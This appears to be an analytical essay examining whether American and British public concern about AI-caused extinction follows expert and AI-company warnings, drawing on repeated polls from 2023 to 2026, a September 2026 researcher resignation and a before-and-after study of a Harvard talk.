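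Suppose a gap of this size has a 10% chance of appearing if people defer to the median expert, a 40% chance if they defer to the loudest experts, and a 40% chance if they judge for themselves. If the three explanations started out equally likely, the gap lowers the probability of deference to the median expert from 33% to 11% and raises each of the others to 44%. The gap is then evidence against deference to the median expert, but it doesn't help distinguish deference to the loudest experts from independent judgement.

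The public could still be deferring even to the median expert. People tend to shift small probabilities towards the middle, so someone who fully accepted the XPT experts' 3% estimate might tell a pollster 15%.

A public estimate *below* the experts' is just as ambiguous. In LEAP, the public gave a much lower probability than experts did to an AI disaster short of extinction. People might have rejected the experts' view, or they might never have heard it, since forecasts of smaller disasters, such as a power cut, get less coverage than warnings of human extinction.

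### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer because doctors told them so, which makes the belief elite-driven, but it is still correct. The students in Oregon who thought botulism killed hundreds of Americans a year didn't get that number from experts, and they were wrong, because it killed two.

The source of a belief does matter if the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose a company would warn about extinction with probability 0.9 whether or not AI was dangerous, because warnings are good for business. Its warning is not evidence of danger. Suppose instead that a scientist would give a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the danger was real should raise that to about 14% after hearing the scientist's warning.

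If that person later learns that the scientist was paid to give the warning regardless of the facts, they should go back to 5%, not to zero, because a worthless warning isn't evidence of safety. Likewise, if critics show that a company profits from fear, people have a reason to ignore the company but not to think that AI is harmless.

Zaller reserved the term "elite domination" for cases where elites lead people to opinions they wouldn't hold if they had the best available information and analysis. This could happen with AI even if every speaker were sincere. A voter who has heard only from the most alarmed researchers might put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, then lower it to 10% after learning how widely researchers disagree. Another who has heard only that AI risk is a hoax might start at zero and raise the estimate after learning the same thing.

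## Did concern follow warnings from experts and companies?

YouGov has asked Americans nearly the same question about AI extinction repeatedly since April 2023. Concern was about as high eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023 as it was in spring 2026, and it fell in between. If warnings had created the public's fear, concern should have risen after major ones like this statement. Another series of warnings, from inside AI companies, made headlines around the world in September 2026, after the spring polling.

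### One question, asked again and again

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 US adults said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, almost six months after the statement, 43% of another 1,989 adults said the same (YouGov, 2023).

Concern fell further in 2024, to 36% in a YouGov survey at the end of the year, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing news site. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and to 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

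| Date | Event | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in AI development | |
| 3 April 2023 | | 46% |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
| 20 November 2023 | | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | | 43% |
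| 31 March–2 April 2026 | | 45% |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning | |
| September 2026 | | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The question's wording hardly changed, except that the 2026 version spells out "artificial intelligence (AI)". In April 2023 it was the last of three questions, while in 2026 it came near the end of a long survey, after people had rated their concern about deepfakes, job losses and other harms. Rating those harms first could have made extinction seem either more plausible or less important.

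The extinction statement doesn't seem to have raised concern for long, though concern may have jumped in June and faded by November. The small fall in concern between April and November 2023 may not be real, since the difference has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, but a lasting rise is unlikely. The share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%.

Before the 2023 statement came out, 46% of Americans were already concerned, so the statement probably didn't create the public's concern. Twelve days before the April poll, however, the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter, in which it asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Some respondents had probably heard about it, so the results don't show that people had worked out the danger for themselves.

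The fall to 36% is harder to reconcile with the elite-driven claim, because the warnings didn't stop. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and spoke out about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics that October and used the occasion to warn about AI again, about seven weeks before YouGov recorded its lowest figure. The claim could still hold if people got used to the warnings, or if most Americans stopped hearing them during an election year. To test this, a researcher would have to count how often the news covered human extinction from AI each month.

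Concern rose by nine points between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026, which is more than the margin of error of about 5.5 points for a change between two surveys of this size. So most of the recovery came before the warnings of September 2026.

### Concern about extinction and the general mood

Over the same period, Americans also became more negative about AI in general. The share who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

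Extinction concern may therefore depend partly on how people feel about AI overall. Someone who has come to dislike AI because of fake videos or a lost job may also say they are "somewhat concerned" about extinction, without having heard anything new about it. This fits the explanation based on general distrust better than the one based on warnings. But warnings about extinction could also have made people more negative about everything AI does.

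Worry about jobs is an obvious reason for the change in mood. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

Young adults' views changed the most. Gallup found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024. *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (Pew Research Center, 2026) used a survey from late June, more than two months before Coxon resigned. Young people had therefore become much more worried before company insiders' warnings in September, which suggests those warnings were not the source of public worry.

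In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. This suggests that using AI regularly doesn't make most people gloomier about it, although people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

### What people thought before ChatGPT

British polls go back further. In 2016 YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 5% chose robots or AI. That share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in early summer 2023, as YouGov (2023) reported about a week after the extinction statement. No other cause's share rose in that time.

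The ten-point rise occurred over a period that included ChatGPT's release, the open letter and the statement, so it can't show which of them mattered. American results suggest that the statement didn't cause all of it. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction had already risen by April 2023, before the statement.

The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%, about the same as the year before. People seem to have ranked AI higher among the possible causes without thinking extinction itself more likely. This supports the weaker version of the elite-driven claim, in which warnings and news draw attention to AI but don't make people expect extinction.

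Britons also wanted protection from AI before many of them named it as a likely cause of human extinction. In 2023, 64% said the government should have realistic plans for dealing with threats from robots and AI, up from 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Nearly half of the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT was released.

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023 about their attitudes to AI, especially whether AI systems could have feelings. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found that Americans were significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 and expected more harm from it. But only nine of the 93 comparisons in the full report showed statistically significant changes, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% threshold. ChatGPT and the heavy news coverage of it changed some attitudes, including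 how threatened people felt by AI, but most stayed roughly the same.

Even these early surveys don't show what people would think without any influence from elites. In 2018, 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents chose the answer that mentioned possible extinction, but Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had been warning about AI since 2014. The surveys show that the concern began before 2023, but not whether it came from earlier experts, films or people's own reasoning.

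### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Coxon accused both companies of taking too little care as they race towards AI that can improve itself. He also called for companies to coordinate and said that safety decisions should not be left to their internal discussions alone, according to Kanchwala's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026).

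Coxon said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The number that became famous came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reported that other experts at AI labs privately feared a double-digit risk.

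The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, soon mixed up the two warnings. It attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon and made the deadline about six years earlier, although the article itself had the details right. This mistake makes the warning much more alarming, because at a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

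CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all covered the estimate by Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A few days after Coxon resigned from the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Americans could hear similar warnings from all three within about a week.

None of them held the typical expert's view, so anyone who learned about the risk from September's headlines learned about it from unusually worried people. Three months earlier, even assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert had put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger gave extinction, a worse outcome, at least twice that chance over less than half as many years.

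### Did September change people's minds?

Several pollsters found high concern that month, but most of their questions were new. Public First, Quinnipiac and CBS News interviewed Americans or published results after Coxon resigned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who told Public First that the risk was at least moderate. Because there is no earlier answer to the same question, nobody can say how much of the 63% was due to the warnings.

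A majority of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity long before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles makes this point by citing the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, in which 53% thought so. In the same poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. Respondents can't have been reacting to warnings that came 11 months later, though they could have been reacting to earlier ones.

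YouGov had been asking its extinction question since 2023, which allows a partial comparison. In September 2026, it found that concern had reached 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, almost the same as in 2023. If liberals are 25% of adults, conservatives are 35%, and 45% of everyone else was concerned, the national figure would be roughly 49%. That is four points above the spring result, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

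If people who are neither liberal nor conservative had become much more worried, with 60% of them concerned, the national figure would be higher, at about 55%. So the ideological figures are consistent with either a small or a fairly large effect of September's warnings. If some interviews took place before 8 September, the warnings would account for even less of the change.

Quinnipiac University's polls allow a cleaner comparison, but only of views about AI in daily life. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. This is weak evidence about whether the warnings raised concern about extinction, because someone could be persuaded that AI might kill everyone in ten years and still find it useful in daily life.

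YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) used a poll from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also linked its results to that week's warnings. Both headlines suggest that worry grew, but they are about AI's risks and effects in general, and Americans' worry was already growing before September.

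The public's concerns also didn't seem to fully match the warnings. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about AI that people can't control. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. If most people had been repeating what they heard from AI researchers that month, the second answer should have been more common.

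The public supported slowing AI down before the companies did. Most Americans already supported a pause on some AI research in April 2023, more than three years before Amodei's essay, so they can't have been following him. They may have been following the scientists and campaigners behind the open letter.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

Political division over AI is fairly new. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals. Clearer Thinking, which runs studies in psychology, found in an earlier survey that political alignment had no significant effect on how worried people were about AI overall. Combined, all the personal characteristics it looked at explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

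The change since then looks like what Zaller's theory predicts when political leaders start to disagree. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Common Dreams reported in mid-September that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to slow AI down until the government had rules for it, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Conservatives and liberals could hear the same researchers but get opposite advice from political leaders about whether to believe them.

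The partisan divide had begun to appear before September, however. According to YouGov, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned in March 2026 that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society. In the poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was much larger in that poll, but the questions were different, so the results don't show that the divide widened in September.

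This result supports a limited version of the claim that elites drive concern, in which party leaders influence who accepts a warning. It is weaker evidence that scientists or companies persuaded anyone. Liberals could have become more worried because they trust scientists, because they dislike the technology executives who have grown close to a Republican president, or because people tend to worry more when the other party is in power.

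Conservatives experienced the same three years of warnings, AI progress and incidents, but were no more concerned at the end than at the start. Warnings therefore can't have a large effect on everyone who hears them, unless something else cancelled out the effect among conservatives.

### Can people defer to leaders they don't trust?

By September 2026 few Americans trusted the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not much and 45% had none. Distrust was already common in 2023, well before September's events, when the Sentience Institute found that 23% of Americans trusted AI companies.

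In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 26% of Americans did not express distrust, so even if all of them were concerned, another 47% were both concerned and distrustful. That is nearly two-thirds of those who were concerned.

It is therefore unlikely that most worried Americans are worried simply because they trust what AI executives say. The result fits better with the idea that people distrust these companies and so expect bad things from their products. Quinnipiac could test this more directly by comparing concern among people who do and don't trust the executives.

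People sometimes believe a speaker they distrust, though. If a car company announces that its brakes may fail, even someone who thinks the company is dishonest will probably stop driving the car, because a dishonest company would have hidden the problem. An executive's warning that AI might kill everyone could be convincing for the same reason, but only to listeners who think the warning is bad for business. Many critics of AI companies think it is good for business.

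Quinnipiac's question was also limited to leaders. Coxon gave up his job to criticise two of the leading companies, so people who distrust those companies have more reason to believe him. Hubinger is harder to classify because he works for Anthropic but is a scientist, and his comments about its lack of a plan were unflattering. A person could reject everything Amodei says and still take the danger seriously because of Coxon or Hubinger.

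Some evidence suggests that the public is willing to listen to scientists. In a 2025–26 survey by DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, 73% of adults said scientists should take an active role in informing policy debates. People who want to hear from scientists may not believe them about AI, and Britons may differ from Americans. Even so, it is plausible that the public defers to scientists, which is not the case for executives.

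People who consider themselves well informed are also more worried. In YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Well-informed people are more likely to know what scientists have said, so they may be deferring to scientists, but they may equally have worked out the danger for themselves as they learned about AI. Experience in the industry seems to matter less. In March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end humanity, compared with 41% of all respondents.

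### What happens when people hear the arguments

Repeated polls can show that concern rose after a warning, but not that the warning caused the rise. To test the cause, researchers need to question people before and after they hear the warning, ideally alongside a similar group that doesn't hear it. The Existential Risk Observatory took before-and-after measurements in its tests of articles and videos, and a single item raised the mean estimate by several points.

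The Harvard event of March 2026 had a similar effect with a much longer message. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

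*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the median estimate of the 89 matched attendees as 50% before the event and 70% after it. These medians make the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer.

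The people who had heard the least about the subject changed the most. The mean rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little, by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts. Similarly, in Field's study of AI researchers, reading a short warning barely changed their opinions. Warnings seem to work best on people who are new to them, which may help explain why the national figures didn't keep rising through years of further warnings.

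The share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimate tended to become more confident in it, which suggests that they felt they had learned something and weren't just guessing differently.

These results may not apply to the public, because the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title and many were already worried. The study also had no comparison group. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 didn't complete the second, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave. Some who stayed may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk.

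Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave no higher estimates than people who had heard little. If exposure to the arguments were the main reason for concern, the first group should have been more worried. But the audience was unusual, because people who knew little about AI risk and weren't worried about it probably stayed at home. Their absence would hide a difference that exists in the wider population.

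Even taken at face value, the effect may be too small to see in a national poll. If a third of American adults read about Coxon and Hubinger in September, and each raised their estimate by 7 points, the national mean would rise by just over 2 points. Many of those people would already have been "somewhat concerned" and would stay in that category, so the answers to YouGov's question might not change. A small national change in September is therefore compatible with warnings that persuade people.

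The Harvard study and the Observatory's tests support the claim that campaigners can raise concern, but they don't show how much of the existing concern came from campaigners, or whether people were responding to the argument or to the person making it. An experiment could test the latter by giving four groups the same short warning, attributed to an AI executive, a university scientist, a researcher who had just resigned, or nobody. A fifth group would read about something else. If the unsigned warning raised concern as much as the others, people would be responding to the argument. If only the scientist's version raised concern, they would be deferring to scientists. The researchers would need to ask participants again a few weeks later, because an effect that disappears by then can't explain why nearly half of Americans have been concerned for most of the past three years.
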